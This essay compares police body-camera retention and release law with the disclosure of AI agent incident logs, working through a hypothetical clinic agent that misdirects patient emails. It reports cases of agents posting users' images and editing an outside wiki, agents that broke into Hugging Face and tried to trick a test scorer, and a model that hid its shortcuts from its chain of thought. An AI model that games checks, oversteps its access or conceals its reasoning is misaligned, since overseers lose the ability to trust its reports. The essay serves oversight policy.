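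The agents had posted the images at unlisted web addresses, which protect a picture only as long as nobody knows the address. A complete log of the incident would probably contain each address and perhaps the image itself. Publishing it while some images were still online would have shown anyone where to find them. Victims' data can be part of the evidence of misconduct, much as a video of an officer wrongly searching a woman's bedroom also shows the bedroom. In OpenAI's case, the public could have learned most of what it needed from the rest of the log: what task the agent had, why it uploaded a user's image, and whether there was any attempt to stop it.

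### What to publish instead

A custodian who doesn't trust redaction can release something other than an edited log. The table shows five options for the misdirected email. The number of searches in the table is invented.

| Alternative | What the reader gets | Does it hide Dana and Daniel? | Does it hide the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | "A fault caused one patient's details to reach another patient." | Yes | It shows the result but not the cause |
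| Paraphrase of the agent's reasoning | "The agent found two records and used the most suitable details." | Mostly | Yes |
| Counts | In 1,000 searches, 40 found more than one patient. The agent asked staff about none of them. | Yes, unless the numbers are very small | It shows a pattern but not what happened to Dana |
| Supervised viewing | The whole log, in a room, with no copy | Not from the viewer | Not from the viewer, but the public sees nothing |
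| Consistent labels | "The agent sends Patient A's details to Patient B's address." | Their names, but not the context | No |

Summaries protect people best, but they also give the most power to the custodian who writes them, who can leave out an entire incident. In September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki. The wiki had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. A summary is acceptable only when an outsider with the full log has checked it.

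Paraphrase is the weakest choice because it loses the agent's exact words, as in the published report on the Hugging Face attack, and still leaves the facts that identify people. Pham and colleagues tried software that rewrote programmers' messages in a uniform style, but it made almost no difference to the attack on their anonymity. A human editor can do better by leaving out revealing facts, but that turns the paraphrase into a summary.

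Counts are useful because other clinics could learn from the invented numbers in the table that the agent has a dangerous habit, which they could not learn from Dana's log alone. But a count depends on what the custodian treats as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsettled whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. A company could describe a thousand misdirected emails from one fault as a single incident. Similarly, the 53 instances that OpenAI reported could be 53 images, or 53 users who had each uploaded several, as The Brussels Times points out in *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026). A count should come with a definition of what was counted and the total number of runs the company searched.

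Supervised viewing keeps the evidence intact, and the custodian can make it safer by keeping the viewing room offline. When Wen and Li took away web search, the share of interviews for which the model Kimi K3 made a confident identification fell from 39.4% to 12.3%. So an AI tool that helps an investigator read the log should not have web access unless the investigation needs it. Telling the tool to respect privacy isn't enough. Models given such an instruction named far fewer people, but in 37% of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found it during its search, so the name would be in the tool's own log.

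Some custodians discard whole runs instead of redacting them. *TrajLong* (2026) describes a training set of logs from agents that did real software and office work. The set excludes every run that involved internal documents, prominently named a company or seemed to contain sensitive information, as well as every run labelled unsafe. These rules are sensible for a training set, since a model shouldn't learn from unsafe behaviour. But the same collection would be useless as a public record of what agents do, because it would show no misbehaviour.

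Another option is to publish only staged runs. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for finding the cause when a group of agents fails, uses records of agents doing public test tasks in a browser with no personal history. Researchers filtered the records automatically, then inspected each one by hand. Staged runs like these protect people well and show a good deal about how agents fail. In the clinic case, the software company could repeat the receptionist's request with two made-up patients and publish that run in full. But the rerun would show only that the fault could occur. The agent may also behave differently the second time, so the company should not offer a rerun as a substitute for the record.

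For most incidents that deserve publication, consistent labels are the best starting point. They hide the names but, unlike blacking out, still let readers see that Patient A's details went to Patient B. Xia and Park's tool applies a similar idea inside the agent's working transcript. It replaces file paths with labels that keep the paths' structure, swaps passwords for fake ones in the same format, and detects when a later step refers to an earlier item.

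In Xia and Park's tests on staged coding transcripts, none of the 852 real credentials they planted got through. Agents working from the altered transcripts completed nearly as many tasks as agents with the originals, while ordinary redaction cut their success rate to 2.5%. If an agent can't follow a transcript after ordinary redaction, a human investigator will probably struggle too. However, the planted credentials had known forms, unlike strangers' messages in a real inbox.

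Replacing personal details with placeholders can also preserve the evidence of which agent did what. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) tested a method that hides a signal in text as agents write it, so that an auditor can later tell which agent wrote each passage. The method worked almost as well after the researchers replaced names, emails and phone numbers with placeholders.

A person still has to decide how much of the context to redact. The clinic could change "cardiology, Thursday 10:30" to "a hospital appointment" without hiding anything about the mistake, since the type of visit played no part in it. But removing the fact that Daniel's address was the more recent one would hide the reason the agent gave. The software company should not make these choices alone. Someone outside the company should compare the full log with the published version and state publicly whether the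 redactions change the account of what the agent did.

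## Have body cameras and release rules made police more accountable?

Storing, releasing and redacting footage costs money, and some people lose privacy. Whether the police have become more accountable in return depends partly on what people mean by "accountable". Some mean that officers behave better when a camera is running. Others mean that investigators can settle complaints that used to rest on one person's word against another's, or that a police department has to act once a video is published. Most research has examined officers' behaviour, but there is better evidence that cameras help investigations.

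### Do officers behave better on camera?

In *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe what was then the largest trial of its kind, with 2,224 police officers in Washington, D.C. They randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed both groups for at least seven months. The officers mostly kept to their assignments. Those assigned cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for those assigned none.

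The cameras made no detectable difference to how often officers used force, drew complaints or arrested people for disorderly conduct. The researchers considered why they might have missed an effect. Officers with and without cameras often answered the same calls, so the cameras could have restrained both groups, but neither group's record changed when the cameras arrived. Bystanders' phones might already have been restraining officers, but the cameras made no difference at night either, when fewer people are filming. The researchers could count only the force that officers reported, though they thought it implausible that cameras had greatly reduced unreported force while leaving reported force unchanged. Perhaps the cameras made no difference because officers stop thinking about them.

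Two reviews combine the results of such studies. Lum, Koper and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, pooled 30 studies of cameras completed by September 2019. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, ten on cameras and the rest on training and other policies. The second review partly updates the first, so the two don't independently confirm each other. The ranges in the table show how far chance alone could have moved each result.

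| Evidence | Use of force (95% range) | Complaints (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Yokum and colleagues, Washington, D.C. | 74 more per 1,000 officers a year (97 fewer to 245 more) | 57 more per 1,000 officers a year (23 fewer to 137 more) |
| Lum and colleagues, cameras only | 6.8% fewer (19.5% fewer to 7.9% more) | 16.6% fewer (30.0% fewer to 0.7% fewer) |
| Jefferys and colleagues, all reforms | 11% fewer (25% fewer to 5% more) | 18% fewer (39% fewer to 12% more) |

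The drop in complaints that Lum and colleagues found is the only one of the six results whose range excludes no change. They could not tell why complaints fell. Officers may have treated people better, or people may have become less willing to complain once they knew there was a video.

Cameras may work better under some conditions. In two trials reviewed by Jefferys and colleagues, officers had volunteered to wear cameras, and complaints and use of force fell by 31% on average. Volunteers may be more careful to switch the camera on, but the officers who most need watching are probably the least likely to volunteer. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce force where officers have little choice about when to record, which is another reason to take that choice away from them. Making the camera more obvious seems to do less. In an experiment described by Police1, officers' cameras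 carried a conspicuous "VIDEO & AUDIO" sticker, and the results cast doubt on the assumption that more visible cameras reduce force.

Nearly all this research tested cameras, not release rules. Release rules could matter because officers have little reason to fear a video they expect to stay in the archive. In the Washington trial, officers with and without cameras worked for the same department under the same policy on publishing footage, so the trial could not show what a stricter policy would have done.

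### When somebody reviews the footage

Departments can review only a fraction of what they record, which may be one reason camera trials have had mixed results, according to *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?*, an Arnold Ventures interview with the criminologist Michael White. Researchers have recently begun to test what happens when software reviews the footage.

*Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports randomised trials in two large American agencies. In the agency under a consent decree (a court-supervised agreement to reform), officers had fewer encounters that fell below professional standards. In the other, which had no outside oversight, officers had more encounters that the software rated highly professional.

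*Unprofessionalism Down when Colo. Police Used AI Bodycam Review* (2024), a Denver Post story, gives preliminary figures, apparently from the same research. Police in Aurora, Colorado, used software from the company Truleo to search the audio of body-camera videos for profanity, insults and threats. Such incidents fell by 48% among officers who could check their own scores, and by 67% among officers whose supervisors gave them feedback. The summary that the newspaper obtained had no figure for officers who received no feedback, so part of the drop may have had another cause. Aurora let its one-year, $250,000 contract lapse, and a city spokesman cited inaccurate transcripts.

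A six-month trial of the same software in two Arizona departments had weaker results. According to *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction, but the combined result for both departments depended on the statistical method. Officers whose footage the software reviewed were somewhat more likely to earn high ratings for professionalism, though the difference could have been due to chance.

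Accountability also depends on who reviews the footage. New York police supervisors watched a sample of videos of street stops and judged every stop proper. A court-appointed monitor watched the same videos and found 37% of the stops unconstitutional, according to the news organisation ProPublica. Officers may therefore worry little about reviews by colleagues.

While under federal oversight, the New Orleans police hired four auditors to check whether officers were using their cameras and whether supervisors were flagging bad behaviour. Use of force and complaints fell, and the department credited the cameras and the closer scrutiny. The city was making other reforms under the same oversight, so it is hard to know how much the auditors contributed.

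Software could help outsiders find misconduct that nobody has reported. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, trained models to tell from officers' words whether a conversation had become a stop, which legally requires reasonable suspicion. They concluded that running the models on more New York footage would probably uncover large numbers of stops that officers never documented. They also found that officers used the word "search" in only about 46% of the searches that required consent. Complaints would not have revealed that pattern, because people who don't realise that they can refuse a search have no reason to complain.

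### Complaints with and without video

In a February 2020 report quoted by sourced.press, New York City's Civilian Complaint Review Board (CCRB) said it had reached a clear finding in 76% of the 318 fully investigated complaints for which it had body-camera footage, compared with 39% of those without any video. Footage can make this difference when, for example, a man says that an officer insulted him and the officer denies it, because the board often has no other way to find out what was said.

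Footage has since become routine, and investigators obtained it in 93% of full investigations in 2025, according to CCRB's *Annual Report 2025*. They left 16.22% of the allegations in such cases undecided, the lowest share on record, CCRB (2026) told the city council. In 2024, the share of complaints without a clear finding was already nearly 20 percentage points below the average for the decade before cameras, according to testimony transcribed by citymeetings.nyc (2025).

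A clear finding can also exonerate the officer, so these figures do not show how often the board found misconduct. *This Is What Transparency Looks Like* (Nahra, 2025) cites figures on misconduct findings for a single month, published in 2022. The board upheld complaints in more than two-thirds of the cases it closed that month with body-camera footage, and in one-sixth of those without.

This was not an experiment, and the cases with video may have differed in other ways. But footage probably makes a difference, because complaints without it often fail for lack of evidence, so missing footage can protect an officer. Newsday reported that officers in Suffolk County, New York, failed to switch on their cameras in 83 incidents that the county's Human Rights Commission reviewed over 12 months. The commission agreed with the police's own findings in 87.4% of its cases, but could not agree when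 internal affairs rejected a complaint because video or sound was missing. Internal affairs has agreed to treat a failure to record as a separate allegation, which at least stops officers from benefiting automatically when they leave the camera off.

Video has also changed decisions by prosecutors, who typically rely on the police report to decide how to handle an arrest. *Learning About Police Bias* (Harrington and Shaffer, 2026) studied North Carolina, where police forces adopted body cameras at different times from 2014 to 2019. It found that the cameras cut the incarceration rate for Black people by 10.5%. This is a larger practical effect than most of the trials detected in officers' behaviour. It did not depend on publication, as North Carolina required a court order to publish a video for much of that period.

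However, investigators can establish what happened without the officer being disciplined. In 2024 the New York police closed 890 cases without discipline because the board's recommendations had arrived too close to the 18-month legal deadline. They closed another 128 that way in early 2025, before the police commissioner ended the practice. Nahra describes a complaint about several officers who shoved and insulted protesters in Brooklyn in May 2020. The board watched phone and body-camera footage and, 13 months later, upheld most of the allegations. By the end, two of the officers had retired, and only one officer had received any formal penalty, the loss of ten vacation days.

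### Seventy-nine recordings

ProPublica examined all 101 killings by American police in June 2022 that a research group had recorded. It confirmed that body-camera footage existed for 79 of them. More than a year after the killings, the authorities or the victims' families had released footage of only 33.

The reporters then requested the other 46 videos. Agencies refused or did not reply in 26 cases, eventually handed over the footage for free in six, and asked for a fee in 14. The fees ranged from $19 in Lowndes County, Georgia, to nearly $16,000 in Hillsborough County, Florida. A television station might pay the larger sum for one important video, but a grieving family or a small newspaper probably couldn't.

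In 14 of the 33 deaths where police released footage, they did so because a law or department policy required it, which suggests that such rules do get videos published. But ProPublica's count does not show how often police ignored such rules. New York's police have promised since 2020 to publish video of critical incidents within 30 days. They released footage of 64 out of 380 such incidents and met the deadline twice. A researcher who listed New York as a city with a 30-day deadline would miss how rarely its police met it.

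No study appears to compare police conduct or discipline in places with and without release deadlines. Such a study would be feasible because cities adopted their deadlines in different years, so researchers could compare each city with similar ones that had no deadline. They would need many cities or a long period, since police shootings are rare in any one place. They would also have to check whether the police met the deadlines.

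The closest evidence concerns written records. In June 2020 New York State repealed a law that had kept police disciplinary files secret. Nahra compared upheld complaints against New York City officers in the 93 days before and after the repeal, adjusting for large protests and the number of arrests. The repeal had no detectable effect on misconduct, even when the comparison was extended to cover 2018 to 2022, but it did lead journalists to write more about misconduct.

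Police may well react differently to video than to the release of disciplinary files, because a file describes a case the department has already decided, while a new recording can show that the department's account is false. The months around the repeal were also unusual because of the pandemic and mass protests. Still, Nahra's result is discouraging for anyone who expects publication alone to improve officers' behaviour.

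### What publication exposed

In September 2017 New York officers shot and killed Miguel Richards, a 31-year-old who was standing almost motionless in his bedroom with a small folding knife. It was the first killing by the city's police recorded on a body camera. The department soon posted an edited video that stopped when the officers fired, and the police commissioner called their restraint "nothing short of exceptional".

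A legal charity sued for the rest, and a judge ordered its release in 2019. The missing minutes showed officers handcuffing Richards as he lay dying and turning him over so roughly that his head hit the floor. More than three minutes passed before anyone gave him medical aid. The department's investigators had already concluded that two officers broke policy by using force without waiting for a supervisor, and had recommended disciplinary charges. The commissioner overruled them and took three vacation days from each officer for stopping for pizza on the way to the call.

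Publication revealed conduct that the department had cut from its own video, but it didn't lead to discipline for the officers. Officials did act in other cases. After Memphis officers fatally beat Tyre Nichols in January 2023, footage contradicted the first police accounts, and five officers faced state and federal charges. The cameras had not prevented the beating. Some of the officers took theirs off, and others hit Nichols knowing that theirs were recording. Prosecutors could have watched the footage without its release, so it is hard to separate the effect of the video from the effect of publishing it.

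The best argument for publishing footage comes from a case in Minneapolis. In 2017, body cameras recorded the police officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on a handcuffed woman's neck for nearly five minutes and, three months later, on a 14-year-old boy for 15 minutes. Supervisors watched the footage and cleared Chauvin both times. The city fought to keep the videos private until a judge ordered their release in 2023, three years after Chauvin murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. A lawyer for the two earlier victims argues that the department should have fired Chauvin in 2017. Nobody can know whether publication would have forced the department to fire him, but it would have made clearing him much harder to defend.

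Released footage can also lead to policy changes when nobody is punished. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the police banned no-knock warrants, which let officers enter a home without announcing themselves, and adopted new rules for dealing with people in a mental health crisis. Dawn Blagrove, a lawyer who helps families obtain footage, credits these changes to videos that showed what the police had been doing wrong. Policy change may be a more useful precedent for AI agents than punishment, because nobody can discipline an agent.

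### Which of these effects could carry over to agents?

After the misdirected email, the software company can retrain the clinic's scheduling agent, rewrite its instructions or stop it from sending emails without approval, but it can't deter the agent with a penalty. Any deterrent has to work on the company's managers, who decide how much testing to pay for before selling the agent. They may well fear publicity more than a police chief does, because clinics can buy other software and residents can't choose another police force. The camera trials offer little guidance on deterring a company, since they measured how individual officers behaved.

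An agent may still behave differently if it has reason to think someone will check its work, though not necessarily better. Many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face wrongly expected their test's scorer to catch cheating, and they looked for ways to trick it instead of solving the test honestly.

Training can also make a model leave more out of its written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's chain of thought. Shortcuts that the model discussed there fell by 61%, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone who read only the reasoning. But the share of its shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

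Some police officers have similarly performed for the camera, producing recordings that supported false accounts. The deputies in Marion County shouted "Stop resisting!" while they beat a man who had surrendered, and the Baltimore officer staged the discovery of a bag of drugs. Those officers presumably knew what they were doing, but Google's model may not have intended to hide anything. Training penalised reasoning that mentioned shortcuts, so the model produced less of it.

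The Aurora figures are somewhat suspect for the same reason. Truleo's software scored officers' words but not their tone or use of force, so an officer could improve a score by swearing less while using as much force as before. Civil language is valuable in itself, and the officers may also have become gentler, but the software could not have detected that.

Suppose the software company learned that journalists would read its agent's chain of thought, and trained the agent to avoid reasoning that looked careless. Entry 4 of the clinic's log might then omit that two records matched, but the email would still go to Daniel. A release rule could therefore damage the evidence it was meant to reveal. To prevent this, developers should base penalties on what the agent did, such as which address it used, and not on its written reasoning. An outside assessor with access to the training process could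 check that they did this.

The benefit to investigations carries over more easily because it doesn't require the agent to fear anything. An investigator who has the log can settle many questions that would otherwise depend on the company's word. Missing entries should count against whoever was responsible for keeping them, as Suffolk County's police have begun to accept for missing video. The company's own staff should not be the only reviewers, given how the New York supervisors judged their colleagues' stops.

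A finding about an agent can also have a wider effect than a finding about an officer. Discipline in the Richards case would have affected two people. If an investigator traces the misdirected email to the instruction that lets the agent identify patients by surname and initial, the company can correct that instruction in every clinic that uses the software. But the company must make the correction, and New York's 890 closed cases show how easily a sound finding can have no effect. The investigator should be able to set a deadline for the correction and then request later logs. If the agent still sends emails without asking when two patients match, the correction has failed and the clinics need to know.

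## What happens when body-camera rules are applied to an agent incident?

Police body-camera rules don't bind a private clinic, but applying four of them to an imaginary incident shows where the comparison between footage and agent logs holds. Suppose the clinic's scheduling agent repeats its mistake with Dana Marsh until it has sent 60 patients' details to the wrong people. Dana's email goes out first, on Monday 5 April 2027, and the last one goes out on Friday 23 April. On Monday 26 April a woman rings the clinic because a stranger knows about her biopsy, and the clinic switches the agent off. On 3 May a local reporter asks for the logs, as does Dana, who has heard a rumour.

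Suppose also that the agent handled 3,000 bookings in those three weeks, so 2% of them went wrong. In the table, the clinic corresponds to the police department, the agent to the officer, and the patients to the people on camera.

| Rulebook | What survives | What Dana can see | What the reporter gets | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | All logs until at least 4 June; those relevant to the complaint for at least two years | Whatever the reporter can get | A reply by 13 May, or 27 May with an extension | The clinic, then a court |
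| Colorado | Whatever the state archives' schedule requires | Whatever the reporter can get | The logs by 24 May, or by 10 June if a prosecutor objects | The clinic, on privacy grounds |
| North Carolina | Whatever the state's records schedule requires | Her own part, if the clinic agrees | Nothing without a court order | The clinic, then a judge |
| ICE | Everything, indefinitely for now | Nothing without a federal records request | Nothing, unless ICE decides that release is in its interests or grants a records request | The director, then a court |

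California, North Carolina and ICE reserve their fastest procedures for deaths, serious injuries and, in California, shots fired at someone. A leak of sixty appointments would not qualify for any of them. In California, the reporter would have to make an ordinary public-records request. Agencies must generally respond within 10 days, or 24 with an extension, according to the First Amendment Coalition's *Police Transparency Handbook*, and they may refuse the request.

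Only Colorado's rule gives the reporter a firm date for release, because a complaint is enough to trigger it. Police use of force usually does great harm to one person, while a faulty agent may do modest harm to many people, so a rule for agents needs a trigger based on the number of people harmed as well as the severity of the harm.

### Which logs survive?

Under California's recommended 60-day retention period, the clinic could delete Dana's log on 4 June and the last of the 60 logs on 22 June. According to the text on Counsel Stack, it should keep anything relevant to a complaint for two years, and an informal complaint is enough. The call on 26 April therefore comes early enough to save every log. But the caller complained about one email, and the clinic doesn't yet know about the other 59. If it marks only the caller's log, it may delete Dana's in June in good faith.

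This problem is rare in police complaints because the person complaining can usually say which encounter they mean. An agent's mistakes may have nothing in common except their cause, which nobody knows at the start. The clinic should put a hold on all 3,000 logs, find the 60, and let the rest expire. A short program can find the 60 by comparing the address on each email with the patient's address in the register, without accessing the agent's reasoning.

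The clinic can't rely on software to report an incident, though. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A monitor at the clinic might well have counted all 60 emails as successes, since the mail server accepted them.

Colorado and North Carolina don't specify in their statutes how many days footage must be kept. Colorado's *C.R.S. Section 24-31-902* leaves the period to the state archives' rules, and North Carolina's law has a similar provision. ICE's body-camera directive (2025) requires staff to store all footage indefinitely until the National Archives approves a retention schedule. As a reason for caution, ICE sensibly notes that footage that seems insignificant at the time may turn out to be evidence.

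The same directive forbids recording inside healthcare facilities. Taken literally, it would leave the clinic with no log at all.

That ban makes sense for a camera, which films whoever is in the waiting room. An agent log can be more intrusive because it can hold a whole private task, while a camera records one encounter from the outside. If a man asks an agent to organise the papers for his divorce, the log may contain his bank statements, his wife's emails and the angry letter he decided not to send. This is the most serious difference between the two kinds of record, and a good reason to keep less of a log than of a video.

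But it doesn't justify keeping no record. People remember an encounter with the police, while an agent's work may have no witness. In this incident, the receptionist saw 60 confirmations and no errors.

A log is also easier to separate into parts than a video, because a camera that records a fight also records the room. The clinic could delete the contents of messages after some weeks and keep a list of steps for longer, showing only the time, tool, patient number and address for each. This list would be enough to find all 60 errors, though not to explain them.

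### Who sees them?

Under North Carolina's body-camera law, Dana must ask in writing and either give the date and approximate time of the event or describe it precisely enough to identify the recording. She can do neither, because she has only heard a rumour. The police have reason to ask for these details, since they would otherwise have to search thousands of hours of video for one face. The clinic can find Dana's logs from her patient number in seconds, so the requirement would protect only the clinic. If the clinic hasn't shown her the log by Friday 7 May, she can go to court from that day.

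When police in Colorado kill someone, they must now offer the recordings to the family, who previously had to ask for them. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-190* (2026), which the governor approved in June, police must make reasonable efforts to identify the immediate family. Within 21 days of the incident, they must give each relative the recordings of the death, unless the relative declines. Relatives must have the chance to review them at least 72 hours before the public does.

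This duty would suit the 60 patients well, except for when the 21 days begin. The clinic's deadline for Dana would be 26 April, 21 days after Dana's email and the same day the clinic learned from the first complaint that anything was wrong. If the 21 days began when the clinic discovered the problem, it would have until 17 May to find all 60 patients and give each of them the entries about themselves, with the other patient's details hidden.

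It is harder to say who takes the officer's place under these rules. The agent has no career or reputation to defend, but the receptionist appears in all 3,000 logs if she gave the agent all its tasks. Together, the logs show when she started work each day, how long her breaks were and which patients she asked about, so a manager could learn more about her from them than from watching her work.

She should therefore receive the notice and hearing that North Carolina gives officers before a release. ICE has another rule worth copying, which forbids its staff to record solely to support a disciplinary case or to assess an employee's performance, except in training. Under a similar rule, a clinic could search its logs for the fault but not use them to rate the receptionist. The rule would need an exception for a user who caused the harm. If the receptionist had told the agent to ignore a warning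 about matching names, investigators would need to know, and Dana would have a fair claim to know too.

Investigators need the complete log. Ezell and colleagues suggest an arrangement that would work for the clinic, in which the incident report contains a redacted log, or only the parts that reveal nothing sensitive, and the developer keeps the full version for investigators who request it.

### What can the public see?

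In Colorado, the reporter can get the logs by 24 May only because the woman with the biopsy complained to the clinic. The 2026 act requires the complaint to go to the agency involved, so if she had rung a regulator instead, the reporter would have no deadline. Police have already used the complaint requirement to refuse requests. Roberts, in *Agencies deny reporters' requests for body cam footage of officer-involved shootings*, describes three recent shootings after which reporters could not get the video because nobody had complained of misconduct. The new act lets families get footage of a death without a complaint, but still requires one before the public can get it.

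A patient's objection probably wouldn't stop the release. In *Ion Media Networks, Inc. v. West*, the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld an order to release footage of police killing a child, with the child's head blurred, although the family objected. Redaction would protect the clinic's patients less reliably.

The clinic's more basic objection to the reporter's request is that it isn't a public agency. That is a strong reason not to hand over 3,000 logs, or even 60. But danger to other people can also justify a duty to publish. Airlines are private companies too, and federal investigators publish what their pilots said before a crash. If 200 other clinics use the same agent, they need to know about a fault to protect their patients from it.

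Those clinics would learn little under existing law. American health privacy rules require notice to the press only when a leak affects more than 500 residents of a state. The danger to others justifies publishing the fault, the log entries that show it, and the number of people affected, but it doesn't justify Colorado's requirement to release everything.

A full set of logs may also be more than anyone can read. One person could read sixty logs of six entries each, or 360 entries, in a day. But the investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them enormous. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to record all such incidents systematically and investigate only the most serious in depth. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

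When a single incident produces many transcripts, people can read a random sample drawn by an outsider. If a behaviour occurs in 5% of 1,300 transcripts, a random sample of 100 will miss it about 0.5% of the time. If it occurs in 1%, the sample will miss it about a third of the time. A sample can therefore show what the agents usually did, but it can't reliably rule out rare behaviour, so software should search the remaining transcripts for anything that would change the account. Readers should learn which conclusions came from people and which from software.

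### Secrets and unrepaired faults

Before any expedited release, ICE's press office must confirm that publication won't interfere with an investigation or lawsuit, and the director can still block the release in "compelling circumstances". AI companies could easily claim such circumstances too, sometimes with good reason.

One risk is that a competitor could train its own model to imitate another model's written reasoning (distillation) and so obtain some of its abilities cheaply. This is a minor worry in the clinic case. A competitor would learn almost nothing from sixty short passages about which D. Marsh to email, and "find patients by surname and initial" is embarrassing but hardly secret. The risk is greater with long transcripts of an unreleased model breaking into computers. A company could reasonably give those to an outside reviewer and publish only the passages that bear on the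 cause.

A complete ban on publishing reasoning would also have a drawback. Cotra observes that AI companies learn about one another's work mostly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with competitors is so difficult socially and legally. A public report that helps one company avoid repeating another's accident can therefore also help it catch up. Deciding passage by passage what to publish is tedious, but better than letting the company treat all reasoning as secret.

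An unrepaired fault is a better reason for delay. If the clinic published its logs in May, anyone who read them could register at another clinic under a false name that has Dana's surname and initial, give a new email address, and wait for Dana's appointments to arrive.

If lawmakers extended California's rule for critical incidents to the 60 emails and to unrepaired faults, the clinic could delay release until 10 June, 45 days after the first complaint. To delay longer, it would need to show the danger, reconsider every 30 days, and notify the reporter each time. The California Government Code requires an agency to release a recording promptly once the specific reason for withholding it no longer applies. If the last clinic installed the repair on 20 June, that reason would no longer apply from that day.

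California's phrase "or reasonably should have known" can start the 45 days earlier, which would matter a great deal for agents. The wrong addresses were in the clinic's own records from the first day, and a simple daily check would have found them. If a court decided that the clinic should have run that check on 5 April, the 45 days would end on 20 May, so a company would gain nothing by failing to look. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's draft incident form asks for the start, end and detection dates without formally defining them, so two companies could fill it in differently after the same incident.

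### The cockpit voice recorder

Aviation law offers the strongest alternative to body-camera law as a precedent. *Title 49* of the U.S. Code forbids the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates plane crashes, from publishing any part of a cockpit voice recording. But the board must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant to the accident, either at its public hearing or, if there is none, when it publishes most of its other factual reports. It can also use the recording at any time in its safety recommendations.

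The ban on releasing cockpit audio goes back to a Delta Air Lines crash in 1988. Shortly before take-off, the crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits so that the conversation would be on the recorder "in case we crash". They then failed to set the wing flaps and slats properly, and the plane crashed. According to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026), the released audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline so badly that Congress banned such releases.

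This part of the law fits agent logs poorly because an agent has no voice to protect and no family who would have to hear its last words on the news. A written transcript of speech also loses the speaker's tone, but a verbatim extract from an agent log avoids this problem because the log is already text. After a UPS plane crashed in Louisville in 2025, killing 15 people, a pilot who later heard reconstructed audio thought the crew sounded much calmer than they had seemed in the transcript.

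The better feature is that the NTSB, rather than the airline, chooses the relevant extract after hearing the whole recording. OpenAI, by contrast, decided which of the agents' thoughts the public could read. An independent body that had read all 60 logs could publish the few lines about surnames and addresses and leave out the biopsy.

Aviation law also handles trade secrets better than most footage law, which seldom has to deal with them. The NTSB can disclose a company's trade secrets to the public to protect health and safety. It must first notify those concerned and let them comment, unless the delay would be dangerous. Even when it discloses a secret, the board must preserve confidentiality, which presumably means publishing no more than safety requires. Under such a rule, the software company could explain why its instructions were valuable, but it could not veto their release.

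Courts treat the recording more strictly than ordinary evidence. Under another section of *Title 49* of the U.S. Code, someone suing over a crash can obtain it only if a judge listens to it privately and decides that the published transcript isn't enough for a fair trial. The judge must then restrict the recording's use to that case. This rule would suit a lawsuit in which a patient needed other patients' logs. The same section bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar bar for reports on agent incidents could make companies more candid with investigators, and Dana's lawyers could still ask for the log itself.

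Aviation law is weaker on timing because it sets no deadline in days. The UPS crash happened in 2025, and the NTSB held its hearing in May 2026. Chicago or California would have required a decision about police video much sooner. A technical investigation may need the extra months, but other clinics should not have to wait for a hearing to learn that the agent confuses patients.

The same crash also exposed a gap in the ban. To identify a ringing sound on the recording, investigators made spectrograms, which are images of the sound's frequencies, and put them in the public file. A man with no knowledge of audio used AI tools to turn them back into sound in about ten minutes, and other people posted their own versions online. The NTSB's *Docket Status* described the results as approximations of the cockpit audio. The agency temporarily took down the public files of all its investigations,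 and 41 were still under review at the end of May. Custodians of agent logs should also be careful with anything they compute from a log. Even a table of message lengths and times could help someone who already has part of a conversation to recognise the rest.

### A draft rule

The deadlines in the following rule come mostly from footage law, and its method of choosing what to publish comes from aviation. "Custodian" here includes both the clinic and the software company, each for the part of the log it holds.

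| Clause | Draft text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Custody | The custodian stores the log where the agent cannot change it, sends a daily hash to an outsider, records who opens the log and why, and explains any gap in writing. | Footage law, except for the daily hash, which is an inference |
| 2. Default retention | The custodian keeps the full log for 180 days after the last connected run and then deletes it. | Footage law; starting from the last connected run is an inference |
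| 3. Hold | A complaint, an alert or a legal claim stops the deletion of every log that may share the cause. The custodian reviews the hold every 30 days. | Footage law for complaints; AI incident proposals for longer storage during an investigation; the shared cause and the review are inferences |
| 4. Access by role | Within 21 days of discovery, the custodian tells each person harmed and offers them the entries about them. Investigators can see everything. Users can object before publication. | Colorado's footage law for the offer; AI incident proposals for investigators; users' objections are an inference from officers' rights |
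| 5. Publication | After a death, a serious injury or a fault that harms 50 or more people, an independent body publishes the relevant entries and a count within 45 days of when the custodian knew or should have known. | Footage law for the deadline; cockpit law for the relevant entries; the threshold of 50 is an inference |
| 6. Reviewable refusal | The custodian can ask for a delay or a cut only for a specific written reason, and for 30 days at a time. An outside reviewer with the full log decides. | California's footage law for reasons and reassessment; a footage proposal for outside review; its use against private companies is an inference |

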